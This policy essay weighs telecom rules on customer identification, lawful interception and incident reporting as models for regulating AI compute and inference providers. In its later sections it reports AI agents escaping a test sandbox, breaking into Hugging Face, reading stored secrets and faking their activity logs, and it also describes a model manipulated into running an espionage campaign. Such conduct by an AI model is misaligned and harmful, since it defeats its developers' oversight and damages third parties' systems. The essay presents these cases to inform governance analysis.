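The four conditions for a telecom rule hold only partly for AI compute and inference. Regulators can reach commercial providers, but not proxy services in countries that won't cooperate. A provider can see who a customer claims to be and verify the documents, but it can't see the customer's intentions, and a middleman may hide the real user. Computing power is a useful measure for training to the extent that it still tracks danger, but it hardly works for inference, where one run that uses little computing power can matter more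 than millions of ordinary requests. The condition that harm comes from customers' use is met when someone rents chips or deliberately misuses a model, but not when the provider has tested its own model badly or protected it poorly.

### Privacy and cost

Sixteen groups have opposed the FCC's proposal on identifying customers on privacy grounds, warning that it could end anonymous prepaid phones, as Techdirt's *16 Groups Warn FCC’s New ‘Robocall Plan’ Is Really About Dramatically Undermining* (2026) reports. Journalists' sources and people hiding from a violent partner have good reasons to use such phones. The privacy concern is stronger for AI, because people ask models about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and a verified account links those questions to a legal name.

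Attackers also target stored identity documents. Discord, a messaging company, said in October 2025 that attackers who broke into a contractor's systems may have obtained images of about 70,000 users' government IDs. Davis Wright Tremaine raises this risk in *FCC Proposes to Clarify and Expand Know-Your-Customer Obligations for Voice Providers*, because the FCC's plan would require companies to keep the records for years after a customer left.

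The best reply is to check fewer people. A student who wants help with an essay doesn't need to prove who they are, and a provider could ask for documents only when a customer wanted restricted abilities or very large amounts of computing. A separate company could check the documents and send the provider only a confirmation and a code. A breach at the provider would then do less damage, but some risk would remain because someone has to keep a record linking the code to the person for tracing to be possible. If each customer had a different code at each provider, and matching the codes required legal authority, it would also be harder to build a record of everything a person had asked every model.

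The FCC expects its customer rules to add little cost, because many telephone companies already do such checks. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the upstream-provider rules to be "extremely resource-intensive" for some companies. The cost objection is weak for compute providers. In the example above, each of the four would bill about $35 million, and thoroughly investigating the customer would cost a tiny fraction of that. The objection is stronger for a small inference provider whose typical customer spends a few dollars a month, which is another reason to limit the checks to restricted abilities.

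The FCC's per-call fines would be a poor model for AI. At $2,500 per message, the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic described would have exposed it to a $40 billion fine for being deceived, and a provider facing that risk would have a strong incentive not to look for misuse or report it. It would be better to fine providers that skip the required checks or keep serving a reseller after a credible warning, as telephone companies kept serving SK Teleco. Providers that made reasonable checks and reported what they found should be protected. Small companies could share a verification service to save money, but each should remain liable for the customers it accepts. Otherwise, they would all have an incentive to choose the most lenient service.

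## Lawful interception and access to what users send

A verified name shows who opened an account, but someone has to read what the customer sends to learn what the account is being used for. Suppose the police suspect a man of planning to break into a power company's network. With a wiretap order, they can have his telephone company send them his calls as he speaks. American law makes these orders hard to get. A judge must find probable cause of a serious crime listed in the statute and believe that ordinary methods have failed or probably would fail. The order lasts at most 30 days, and then the police have to ask again.

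Police can demand records that a company already holds. A subpoena is usually enough to get a name and billing address, but police generally need a search warrant to read stored messages. The company may also notice a suspect before the police do, because it monitors its own network for fraud and abuse. It needs no court order for this monitoring, although the law limits what it may pass on.

Live interception mattered so much in telecom because telephone companies don't normally record calls, so the words are gone when the call ends. An inference provider is one end of the conversation, so it has to process every word, and it often keeps the text afterwards. Stored records and the provider's own monitoring can therefore do much of what wiretaps did for telephones.

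### What CALEA requires

Wiretapping once meant attaching wires to the suspect's line. Digital exchanges and mobile phones made that harder, so Congress passed the *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (CALEA) in 1994. The Act required carriers to design their networks so that they could carry out interception orders, but it gave the police no new authority to listen.

A carrier must be able to isolate one subscriber's communications and let the government intercept them as they happen. It must be able to do the same with "call-identifying information", the data showing where a communication came from and where it went. It must deliver both in a form the government can receive outside the carrier's buildings. It must do all this unobtrusively, protecting other customers' privacy and the secrecy of the tap.

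Section 105 of the Act allows an interception within the carrier's "switching premises" to begin only with legal authority and only when one of the carrier's own employees activates it, so an agency can't start one by itself.

Congress limited the burden on carriers. Agencies may not dictate the design of a network or veto a new feature, and a carrier that follows a published industry standard counts as complying. If a carrier reports that it can't run as many simultaneous taps as the government wants, it doesn't have to add capacity until the government agrees to pay for it. A carrier also doesn't have to decrypt what a customer has encrypted, unless the carrier supplied the encryption and holds the information needed to undo it. So if a suspect uses an end-to-end encrypted messaging app, the carrier can comply by handing over the encrypted data.

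The Act covers companies that transmit or switch communications for the public as common carriers, including mobile companies. It exempts information services, which it defines as offering a capability for "generating, acquiring, storing, transforming, processing" or otherwise handling information via telecommunications.

### The 2005 extension to broadband

By 2004 people were making telephone calls over the internet, and the Justice Department asked the FCC to apply CALEA to broadband and internet telephony. This was difficult because the FCC had classed broadband as an information service. The FCC relied instead on a clause it had never used before, which lets it treat a company as a carrier for CALEA's purposes if the company's service replaces "a substantial portion of the local telephone exchange service".

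The FCC's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* (2005) divides the clause into three tests. First, the company must provide switching or transmission, which the FCC took to include internet routers. Second, the service must replace a significant function of an individual subscriber's old telephone service, but it can meet this test even if few people have switched to it. Broadband met the test because in 1994 people reached the internet by dialling up over a telephone line. Third, coverage must be in the public interest, which the FCC judged mainly by the effects on competition, new technology, and public safety and national security.

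The FCC also read the exemption for information services narrowly. Relying on a 1994 House of Representatives report, it reasoned that the exemption covers storing an email but not transmitting it. The same report had indicated that internet service providers were not subject to CALEA, so the FCC was stretching the law. A federal appeals court nevertheless upheld the extension of CALEA in 2006. The extension covers companies that run their own broadband facilities, and internet telephone services that can both call ordinary telephone numbers and receive calls from them.

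### Athens and Salt Typhoon

Intruders can also use the interception functions built into a network. Vodafone's Greek network ran on Ericsson exchanges whose software could copy calls for the police. Vodafone had not bought the separate system that operators use to order taps and log them, so it had no record of when the copying function was used. In 2004, around the time of the Athens Olympics, intruders installed hidden software that switched the function on. For months, the exchanges copied the calls of about 100 people, including the prime minister and several of his ministers, to prepaid mobile phones.

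Ericsson found the software in early 2005 while investigating why some text messages were not arriving. Vodafone then removed it, which warned the intruders and made them harder to trace. The intruders had skilled help or deep knowledge of the exchanges, but they didn't have to write their own call-copying system because Ericsson had already supplied one.

The American case was much larger. Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, began breaking into US carriers in 2021, according to Ramzanali, who counts at least eight victims. The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks* puts the number at nine or more. The hackers took records showing whom people had called, when and from where, and in some cases intercepted audio and texts. They reportedly focused on about 150 prominent people, including Donald Trump and JD Vance. They also reached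 the systems that carriers use to fulfil wiretap requests. In February 2026, an FBI official described the threat as "still very, very much ongoing".

The hackers mostly used stolen passwords and known flaws that carriers had failed to fix, and CALEA does not seem to have given them their way in. The carriers' basic security was so poor that a network without interception functions would probably have had its call records stolen too. But the wiretap systems made the break-in more valuable, since a foreign intelligence service that can see whom the American authorities are tapping may learn which of its agents are under suspicion.

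*US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) describes a June 2022 report, commissioned by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, that found "major structural vulnerabilities" in the country's telephone networks. CISA withheld the report from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden argues that publishing it in 2022 would have given Congress time to require better security and prevent the Salt Typhoon hacks, which is optimistic because the intrusions had begun in 2021. Gallagher's sources also told him that the hackers used one weakness in the report, an old signalling system called SS7, for early reconnaissance but not to get in.

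Intercepted material is also at risk after it reaches the police. In February 2026 the FBI found signs of a breach in a system holding call data from court-approved surveillance and personal details of people under investigation. The intruders used a commercial internet provider's infrastructure to get past the bureau's controls, as Security Boulevard's *FBI is Investigating the ‘Sophisticated’ Hack of Its Surveillance System* (2026) reports. Investigators suspect hackers linked to the Chinese government, according to Security Magazine.

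### The FCC's security ruling and its reversal

On 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office, the FCC responded to the Salt Typhoon hacks by ruling that section 105 of CALEA already required carriers to secure their networks (*Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats*, 2025). The FCC reasoned that because carriers must ensure that "any" interception happens only with legal authority, they must keep out hackers as well as police who exceed their authority. It thought a carrier was unlikely to manage this without changing default passwords, requiring two-factor authentication and patching known vulnerabilities. The FCC also proposed that carriers and many other communications companies certify every year that they had a cybersecurity plan.

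The FCC, under chair Brendan Carr, withdrew both the ruling and the proposal on 20 November 2025. Its order gives three main legal objections. First, the agency could not enforce its reading of CALEA before making rules. Second, section 105 covers only the switching premises, not a carrier's office computers or customer websites. Third, courts have held that "intercept" means capturing a communication in transit, which excludes taking stored records.

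The last two objections are fairly strong readings of the text. They also show that the statute covers little of the Salt Typhoon problem, since the hackers stole stored call records and moved through ordinary network equipment. The FCC could have addressed the first objection by making rules, but it dropped that proposal as well. It relied instead on carriers' voluntary commitments to repair flaws faster, tighten access and share information about threats. Gomez dissented, arguing in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2025) that the hack had shown how little incentive companies have to fix such weaknesses.

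In September 2026 Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz introduced a bill that would also rely on voluntary practices, with optional certification by an outside auditor. So the United States requires carriers to build an access point, but since foreign spies were discovered inside it, the government has mainly asked carriers to protect their networks better. Any law requiring AI companies to build a similar access point should include enforceable security duties from the start.

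### How the police get chatbot records

Investigators can already use the laws on stored records to obtain people's conversations with AI models. OpenAI, for example, asks for a warrant before it discloses the content of chats. In the second half of 2024, it received 71 government requests for user data and disclosed information from 132 accounts. The number of requests has probably grown since then with the use of chatbots.

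Such records can help investigators identify an anonymous user. In a case that became public in October 2025, an undercover American agent was talking online with the suspected operator of a child-abuse site, who mentioned some of his ChatGPT prompts, including a question about Sherlock Holmes meeting a character from *Star Trek*. Agents obtained a warrant ordering OpenAI to identify whoever had typed them. They had largely worked out who he was by other means, but the same method could identify an anonymous attacker whose prompts were found on a hacked computer.

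The Stored Communications Act of 1986 protects messages held by companies that carry communications or offer the public remote storage or processing. An inference provider plausibly fits the second group, but this is not fully settled, because Congress had in mind businesses that rented time on mainframes. A new statute could require a warrant for the content of any conversation with a model, which would give users more certainty and place little burden on investigators.

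Records that a provider promises to delete may also survive. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in the *New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had erased themselves. That duty had ended by late September. Although the case was civil, for several months criminal investigators with a warrant could have obtained conversations that users believed were deleted.

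### Scanning for misuse and telling the police

A warrant helps only if the police already suspect someone. Inference providers can find suspects themselves by running classifiers, smaller models that score requests and answers for signs of misuse. Ramzanali told the Senate that Anthropic disclosed such a case in autumn 2025, in which a Chinese state-linked group had manipulated Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, into automating most of an espionage campaign against 30 targets. Anthropic closed the accounts and alerted the authorities and victims. A wiretap order would not have uncovered the campaign, because nobody outside the company knew whom to tap.

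Scanning is harder when almost every user is innocent. Suppose a provider has 100 million users, 1,000 of whom are planning attacks. A classifier that catches 95 percent of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else would flag 950 attackers and about 100,000 innocent users.

1,000 × 0.95 = 950 attackers flagged

99,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000 innocent users flagged

Fewer than one in a hundred flagged users would be an attacker, so sending every alert to the police would overwhelm them. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest combining signals, so that a possible sign of dangerous content together with a sudden jump in a customer's inference use could justify inspecting particular records. If the jump occurred for 80 percent of the flagged attackers but only 1 percent of the flagged innocent users, 760 attackers and about 1,000 innocent people would remain,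 and staff could review those by hand. In practice the second signal would help less, because professional security testers also ask about hacking and use a lot of inference. Goemans and colleagues would make an exception for verified users whose activity fits their stated purpose.

The provider still has to decide when to involve the police. In August 2025 OpenAI said that trained reviewers look at conversations in which someone seems to be planning to harm others, and that it may tell the police if the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm. Two months earlier it had closed the account of a user in Canada over violent content. Staff considered alerting the police but decided the case did not meet the company's threshold. In February 2026 that user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI then loosened its criteria and told the Canadian government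 that it would refer the same account to the police under the new criteria.

The case is a strong argument for a lower threshold, though it can't show how many harmless people would be reported to the police as a result. American federal law allows but does not require companies to disclose messages in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting companies to report suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety. The EU adopted the Act shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and it is unclear whether a private conversation with a model counts as hosting.

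American law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material. OpenAI sent about 75,000 such reports in the first half of 2025, up from fewer than 1,000 a year earlier. But the statute does not require companies to search for the material, partly for constitutional reasons. If the government compelled a company to search everyone's messages, a court might treat the company as the government's agent and exclude the evidence because no judge had approved the search.

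A duty to report serious threats could follow the same pattern. A provider that actually learned of a credible plan for a large attack would have to report it. The law would leave scanning methods to the model's safety rules. It should also protect providers that make a reasonable judgement in good faith, because otherwise they would report nearly everything to protect themselves, or stop looking for threats.

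### Whether CALEA reaches AI

CALEA's definitions probably exclude inference providers. They exempt services that generate, transform or process information, which is close to a description of what a model does. The FCC could try to apply the replacement clause again, but an inference provider neither switches nor transmits messages between other people, and asking a model a question does not replace any major function of a 1994 telephone line. A company that only forwards requests to other companies' models comes closer to meeting the switching test, since the FCC has treated internet routers as switches, but it would still fail the test of replacing telephone service.

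CALEA covers the broadband company that carries a customer's request to an AI company, but a tap there reveals very little because the customer's software normally encrypts the request and the broadband company has no key. Investigators could see that a suspect had connected to OpenAI for six hours and how much data had passed, but they could not read the conversation. Even if the suspect spoke to a model by telephone, CALEA would apply to the telephone company and not to the company running the model.

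The FCC would also find it harder to extend the law today, because the court that approved the 2005 extension deferred to the agency's reading, and courts no longer do so. Congress would have to pass a new law to require an access point in AI services.

### The case for a mandated access point

Such a law might require inference providers to copy one account's requests and answers to an agency as they occur, under a court order and with an employee activating the tap. Its main advantage would be speed, since an agency watching an attack live could warn the victim and perhaps learn who else was involved. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the two models that broke into the UK AI Security Institute's test network, took 15.4 hours in its median run, so an agency that received the stored record a week later could only reconstruct the attack.

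A live tap would also work on customers whose provider deletes their requests. A mandate could borrow CALEA's rule for mobile phones. If a carrier loses access to a suspect's calls because the phone has moved to another network, it must tell the government which network took over. An application company that moved a suspect's requests from one model to another could have the same duty, so that the investigation could continue.

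If the aim is to stop an attack, the provider can close the account as soon as it sees the danger. The police need a live tap mainly when they want the suspect to carry on, for instance to identify accomplices. Letting the suspect keep using a powerful hacking tool is a serious risk, and an agency would need a plan to cut off the suspect's access to the model before it did any damage.

Interception may also be hard to limit to one person. CALEA requires carriers to isolate one subscriber's communications, but an inference provider may receive the requests of thousands of programmers through Cursor's single account. Unless Cursor labels each person's requests, an order served on the provider would capture everyone's. The order would work better if the police served it on Cursor. A compute provider is even less able to comply, because it may have no readable conversation to copy.

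### The access point as a target

An access point at a large AI company would be more attractive to spies than the one in Athens because it could expose both customers' conversations and which accounts the government was watching. Attackers also have better tools now. A median run against a hardened but undefended network costs $168, so they could afford to try many times.

The content is also unusually revealing. A conversation with a model may contain thoughts that a suspect considered and rejected, which a telephone tap would miss unless the suspect chose to tell someone else. When a programmer asks an AI agent to repair software, the request can include an employer's source code, passwords and messages, so a tap on one person could copy a good part of a company's files.

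Lawrence offers the best evidence that these problems are manageable. American carriers answer thousands of police requests a day even though they compete with one another. Lawrence concludes that AI could have an equivalent system if companies and governments invested enough.

That experience shows that a competitive industry can process lawful requests at scale, but it is much weaker evidence that the industry can prevent unlawful access. The essay dates from early 2024, when Salt Typhoon was already inside the carriers but the public did not know it. The companies with the most developed system for answering police requests were among those that lost control of it. Also, most of the requests Lawrence describes are for existing records, which AI companies can provide without building a live tap.

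A safer arrangement would rely on warrants for stored conversations and let a judge order a provider to keep a particular suspect's future requests for a limited time. The provider would deliver the saved text in batches, from a system not permanently connected to any agency, and outside auditors would check a log of every disclosure. This would be slower than a live feed, but providers could still close an account immediately in an emergency.

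### Encrypted processing

Providers may lose the ability to read requests. In confidential computing, a chip keeps data encrypted in a sealed-off part of its memory, with keys that never leave the chip. Before sending anything, the customer's device checks a signed statement from the chip about which software is running inside. It then encrypts the request so that only that software can open it. This lets the model process the text without the company operating the machine seeing it. Apple has used a similar design for some of its AI features since 2024.

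A warrant served on such a provider might produce only account details. Under CALEA's rule on encryption, a provider that did not hold the keys would have no duty to decrypt. A government could forbid the design, but CALEA bars agencies from doing so with carriers, and many hospitals and banks have good reasons to want the design. A company might react as Apple did in 2025, after the British government reportedly ordered it to provide access to encrypted backups. Apple stopped offering its strongest backup encryption to customers there.

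Providers could still scan for misuse if conversations were encrypted. A classifier running inside the sealed area, next to the model, could refuse dangerous requests or send a brief alert without revealing the conversation. Customers could inspect the software to see exactly what it could report. Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, think that monitoring customers who rent hardware or have highly confidential work might require advances in confidential computing, and they doubt that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legally and commercially viable even then. A customer who rents the chips and installs the software would also have to agree to run the classifier, so the check would be much easier to require of inference providers than of compute providers.

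### What an intercepted conversation can show

Inference providers meet the four conditions for a telecom rule on interception better than anyone else in the chain. A government can reach commercial providers, and these providers can observe the content unless they use encrypted processing. When someone deliberately misuses a model, the harm comes from the customer's use. No measurable quantity tracks that harm, but interception doesn't require one, because a judge decides whether to order it based on the evidence against a particular person.

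Lawful interception produces evidence about the person being monitored. If a suspect asks a model to break into a power company's systems and the model refuses, the transcript helps to prove the suspect's intent. It doesn't show whether the model could have carried out the attack, or whether different wording would have got past the safeguards. A successful attack would show both, but only after the damage had begun.

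The UK AI Security Institute learned what GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra could do by switching off their safeguards and giving them a task no customer had requested. Reading every conversation with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol would have given an agency plenty of evidence about that model's users, but no way of knowing that the two Astra models would get through the institute's network.

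## Reporting outages, breaches and dangerous model behaviour

A developer sometimes learns what its model can do only when a test goes wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets. The public knows about OpenAI's part because OpenAI announced it. California already had a law on reporting dangerous AI incidents, but state officials decided this one did not qualify.

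Telephone companies have less discretion. They must tell the regulator, usually within two hours, if enough customers lose service for long enough. A duty like this needs a trigger that defines which events count, a deadline, a named recipient, rules on who else may read the report, and a specified use for the report once the recipient has it. The trigger is the hardest part to carry over to AI, because one based on lost service would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in.

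### How the FCC counts an outage

The FCC generally requires a report when an outage lasts at least 30 minutes and potentially affects at least 900,000 user-minutes. The rules, published online in eCFR's *Disruptions to Communications*, define user-minutes as the number of users potentially affected multiplied by the outage's length in minutes.

30,000 users × 30 minutes = 900,000 user-minutes

An outage that cuts off 30,000 people for half an hour therefore just meets the reporting threshold, as does one that cuts off 10,000 people for an hour and a half. A million people could lose service for 29 minutes without triggering the rule. The FCC (2004) adopted this measure so that it could apply the same standard to telephone, cable, satellite and mobile networks.

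A half-hour outage that might affect a nuclear power plant, a major military base or a large airport can be reportable however few lines lose service, because these sites are so important.

After discovering an outage, a company normally has 120 minutes to notify the FCC, 72 hours to send an initial report and 30 days to send a final one. Engineers can report an outage before they know the cause, then explain the cause after finishing repairs.

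The FCC presumes that these reports are confidential because they are sensitive for "national security and commercial competitiveness", according to its page on the reporting system. State and federal agencies can read them if they certify that they need to. Those agencies may publish totals only if the figures combine data from at least four companies and nobody can identify any one of them.

During hurricanes and other disasters, companies that report their network's condition daily through a separate system don't have to file ordinary outage reports. In September 2025 the FCC (2025) clarified when this exemption applies. In May 2026 the FCC's *Third Report and Order* (2026) replaced up to ten disaster worksheets with a single form and dropped questions whose answers nobody used. The FCC had found, for example, that cable companies often didn't know which of two categories a lost telephone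 line belonged in, which made both figures unreliable. The order also ended the final disaster report and exempted companies that own no network facilities, both from 30 June, according to TLP's *FCC Publishes Report and Order to Modernize DIRS in Federal Register* (2026). The 900,000 user-minute threshold for ordinary outages stayed the same.

### One set of European deadlines for telecom and cloud companies

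The EU's NIS2 directive, a cybersecurity law for critical industries, covers telecom operators, cloud companies and data centres. In October 2024, it replaced the EU's separate reporting rules for telecom.

According to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, a company must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due a month after the notification. The authority must give the company initial feedback within 24 hours where possible. This gives a company under attack a reason to report early, since it may get help.

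The trigger is broader than the FCC's. An incident is significant if it causes or could cause severe disruption or financial loss, or considerable damage to other people. A 2024 regulation sets more exact tests for cloud companies. An outage qualifies if it makes a cloud service completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes. A suspected attack that compromises customers' data also qualifies, even if the service keeps running.

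Compute providers in Europe already have to report outages and break-ins. An inference provider may also count as a cloud company, but the legal definition is based on flexible access to shared computing resources, which fits a company renting out chips better than one selling a model's answers.

NIS2 binds companies only once each country has written it into national law, which has gone slowly. The deadline was October 2024, but ENISA's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026) said that only 18 of the 27 member states had notified full or partial adoption. ENISA was still working on a common framework for incident reports.

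### What telecom regulators have learned from the reports

European telecom operators have had to report serious incidents for well over a decade, and ENISA publishes the combined results. *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Carvalho and Taurins, 2025) records 188 incidents in 2024, up from 156 in 2023 and the most so far. But customers lost 1,743 million user-hours of service, less than half the 3,906 million lost in 2023.

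System failures caused 113 of the incidents, human error 35, natural events 25 and malicious acts only 15. But the average natural event led to about 24 million lost user-hours, compared with under 5 million for the average system failure. Cable cuts were the most common technical cause, but faulty software updates led to more lost user-hours, 515 million against 331 million. A single operator with two or three bad incidents a year could not have found these patterns in its own records.

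The number of reported incidents depends heavily on where regulators set the reporting threshold. ANCOM, the Romanian regulator, recorded 863 incidents involving mobile base stations in 2025, more than four times ENISA's count for all of Europe the year before. ENISA receives reports of only the largest incidents. Most countries have lowered their own thresholds in recent years, which may explain part of the rise in ENISA's count.

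ENISA's wider statistics, which add other industries to telecom, are less reliable. Otmar Lendl of Austria's computer emergency team pointed out in CERT.at's *Incident Reporting* (2026) that malicious acts overtook system failures in 2025, after trailing far behind for years. ENISA did not explain whether attacks had increased or countries had begun to report differently as they adopted NIS2. Lendl also suspects that a small country with low reporting thresholds could outweigh several large ones, and doesn't think the figures are fit for making decisions. That seems right for the combined totals. The telecom findings about causes are more useful, because the threshold for reporting an outage doesn't change what caused it.

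For AI, the most important gap in the telecom data is the lack of near misses. ENISA's reporting form has a category for them, such as an attack that ended up in a decoy network, but of the 188 incidents in 2024, 178 were outages and only one was a near miss. National regulators had agreed to concentrate on outages, which is reasonable when the main danger is loss of telephone service. A regulator of dangerous AI capabilities would want near-miss reports most of all, because a warning that comes once the harm is large enough to measure is too late to prevent it.

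### The AI reporting duties

California's SB 53 has required frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar duty from 2027. In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, specifies the deadlines. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would create a federal reporting duty.

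| | Status | What a developer must report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Theft of a model's parameters, or loss of control of a model, that kills or injures someone; catastrophic harm; a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows greater catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Governor's Office of Emergency Services; police or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases |
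| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect January 2027 | Largely the same as California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| AI Act and code of practice (EU) | Duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Serious harm to people, property, the environment or fundamental rights; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; under the code, also serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, and 5 for a cybersecurity breach | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
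| FRONTIER Act (US) | Bill | Any unauthorised access to a model's parameters; any loss of control; catastrophic harm; deception, as in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | A new Under Secretary of Commerce; police in the 24-hour cases |

The American texts use similar language but differ on loss of control. In both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. But SB 53 covers loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, a limit that California's legislators added late in the drafting. The FRONTIER Act has no such limit, so a developer that briefly lost control of a model would have to report it even if it caused no harm.

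The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing their own incident-reporting duties on developers. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the laws the sponsors have in mind. If the act passed, a single broader federal law would replace one state law with a narrow trigger and another that is about to take effect.

Nobody outside the governments concerned knows how many incidents developers have reported. California exempts the reports from its public-records law (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) and does not have to publish an anonymised summary until 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August 2026 that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that neither California nor the federal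 government could tell how often models under development had escaped at companies that did not disclose it.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The July incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI was running many copies of them at once as agents in a test of how well they could exploit software flaws. It had switched off their safeguards to measure their full ability, much as the UK AI Security Institute did with the Astra models. The agents were supposed to reach the internet only through an internal service that supplied software packages.

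OpenAI later published a technical report, which supplies most of these dates:

- **8 May.** An agent in an unrelated training run tries to reach the internet through the software service and fails.
- **26 May.** Agents succeed in reaching the internet, and a team at OpenAI notices some of this activity. Agents also use other people's exposed passwords to create files on Hugging Face.
- **26–27 June.** Agents taking the hacking test gain administrator control of the software service. A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff trace it to the test. The on-call staff advise that the test need not stop.
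- **4–7 July.** The agents' activity overloads the service and it fails. Responders discover the break-in, take the service offline and tell its maker about the flaw. Testing resumes on 7 July.
- **8–9 July.** Agents reach the internet again through a different flaw.
- **11–13 July.** Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's live systems, looking for answers to the test.
- **16 July.** Hugging Face announces that someone has breached its systems.
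- **19–20 July.** OpenAI notices suspicious activity on its own network, connects it to the breach and tells Hugging Face.
- **21 July.** OpenAI announces that its models were responsible.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own. It dates the start of the attack to 9 July and counted about 17,600 actions, most of which achieved nothing, according to Fortune (2026). The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also read 956 stored passwords and other secrets inside OpenAI.

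OpenAI later disclosed that the agents had also reached customers' systems at other AI infrastructure companies, which it had not said at first (ThaiCERT, *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape*, 2026). In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta each said that their models had broken into real systems during testing.

### What each rule would have required

The incident scores zero user-minutes under the FCC's formula because nobody lost telephone service. A version of the rule that counted lost access to ChatGPT would also have given zero, since OpenAI found no effect on the availability of its products. The only outage, on 4 July, affected the internal software service, which had no outside customers. The Salt Typhoon hackers, who stole call records from American carriers, likewise had good reason to keep the networks running.

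NIS2 could have applied to Hugging Face as the victim, if it counts as a cloud company under the directive. If Hugging Face knew of the breach by 13 July, it would have owed an early warning by 14 July, a notification by 16 July and a final report in mid-August. The first two reports couldn't have identified the attacker, because only OpenAI had the records to do that, and it did not make the connection until 20 July.

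California's emergency office told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage could not have reached $1 billion. If the law had applied, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report, 15 days after it made the connection.

The state's conclusion is harder to defend on deception. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated with OpenAI's permission and found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. SB 53 covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, except in a test "designed to elicit" that behaviour. KQED reads the law as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed it to measure hacking, and nobody had asked the agents to falsify logs. The law also requires the deception to show a greater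 risk of catastrophe, and the state could reasonably have found that it did not. The state has not explained its reasoning in detail, so other developers can't tell whether they would have to report a similar case.

The RAISE Act was not yet in force. Its definitions are close to California's, so it would probably have led to the same argument, with a deadline of 23 July.

Under the EU code of practice, a cyberattack by a model counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, so OpenAI's first report would have been due by 25 July. The code then calls for updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. OpenAI could argue that the AI Act exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market. That argument is stronger for the research model than for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it would be strange for the exemption to cover an attack on someone else's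 live servers.

The FRONTIER Act would have applied most clearly, because agents that leave their test environment and attack another company are out of their developer's control in any ordinary sense of the phrase. The 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. If that period started on 20 July, OpenAI would have had to report by 23 July.

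OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, before any of these deadlines, so the government would have learned little from a report about the July attack that it couldn't read in the news. But on 5 July, responders had found that agents had taken over an internal service. If that was a loss of control, the FRONTIER Act would have required a report by 8 July, three days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. If the unauthorised internet access that staff saw on 26 May was also a loss of control, a report on that would have been due by 29 May.

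A report on 8 July might not have prevented anything, because OpenAI's own responders knew far more than an official reading a form would have, and testing had already resumed. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the agents' communication with each other. A legal duty to report would have made someone senior read the evidence from May and June together and decide what it meant, which apparently nobody did.

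### A trigger that doesn't count users

User-minutes work for telephone outages because the harm is lost service, which grows with the number of people affected and how long they go without it. No comparable quantity exists for a model that breaks out of a test. The number of agents would be a poor substitute, because although Mission Local reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, a single more capable agent might have done the same damage. Such incidents therefore do not meet one of the four conditions for a telecom rule, that there be a measurable quantity.

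The FCC's exceptions for airports and nuclear plants are a better model, because they depend on what an outage touches. An AI rule could similarly list boundaries whose crossing is reportable in itself. A developer would report if a model:

- reached a network that the developer had meant to keep it off;
- used passwords or accounts that nobody had given it;
- entered another organisation's systems without permission;
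- tampered with the records of its own activity;
- kept working after someone had ordered it to stop.

A developer can check its logs for most of these without estimating how many people might have died, so the condition about observation largely holds. It holds less well than in telecom, where customers complain to a telephone company within minutes. OpenAI noticed the July attack six days after it had ended.

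American and European governments can regulate the largest Western developers, but the rules do little about a developer in a country that ignores them. No customer was involved in the Hugging Face attack, but an incident report doesn't need the condition about customers' use.

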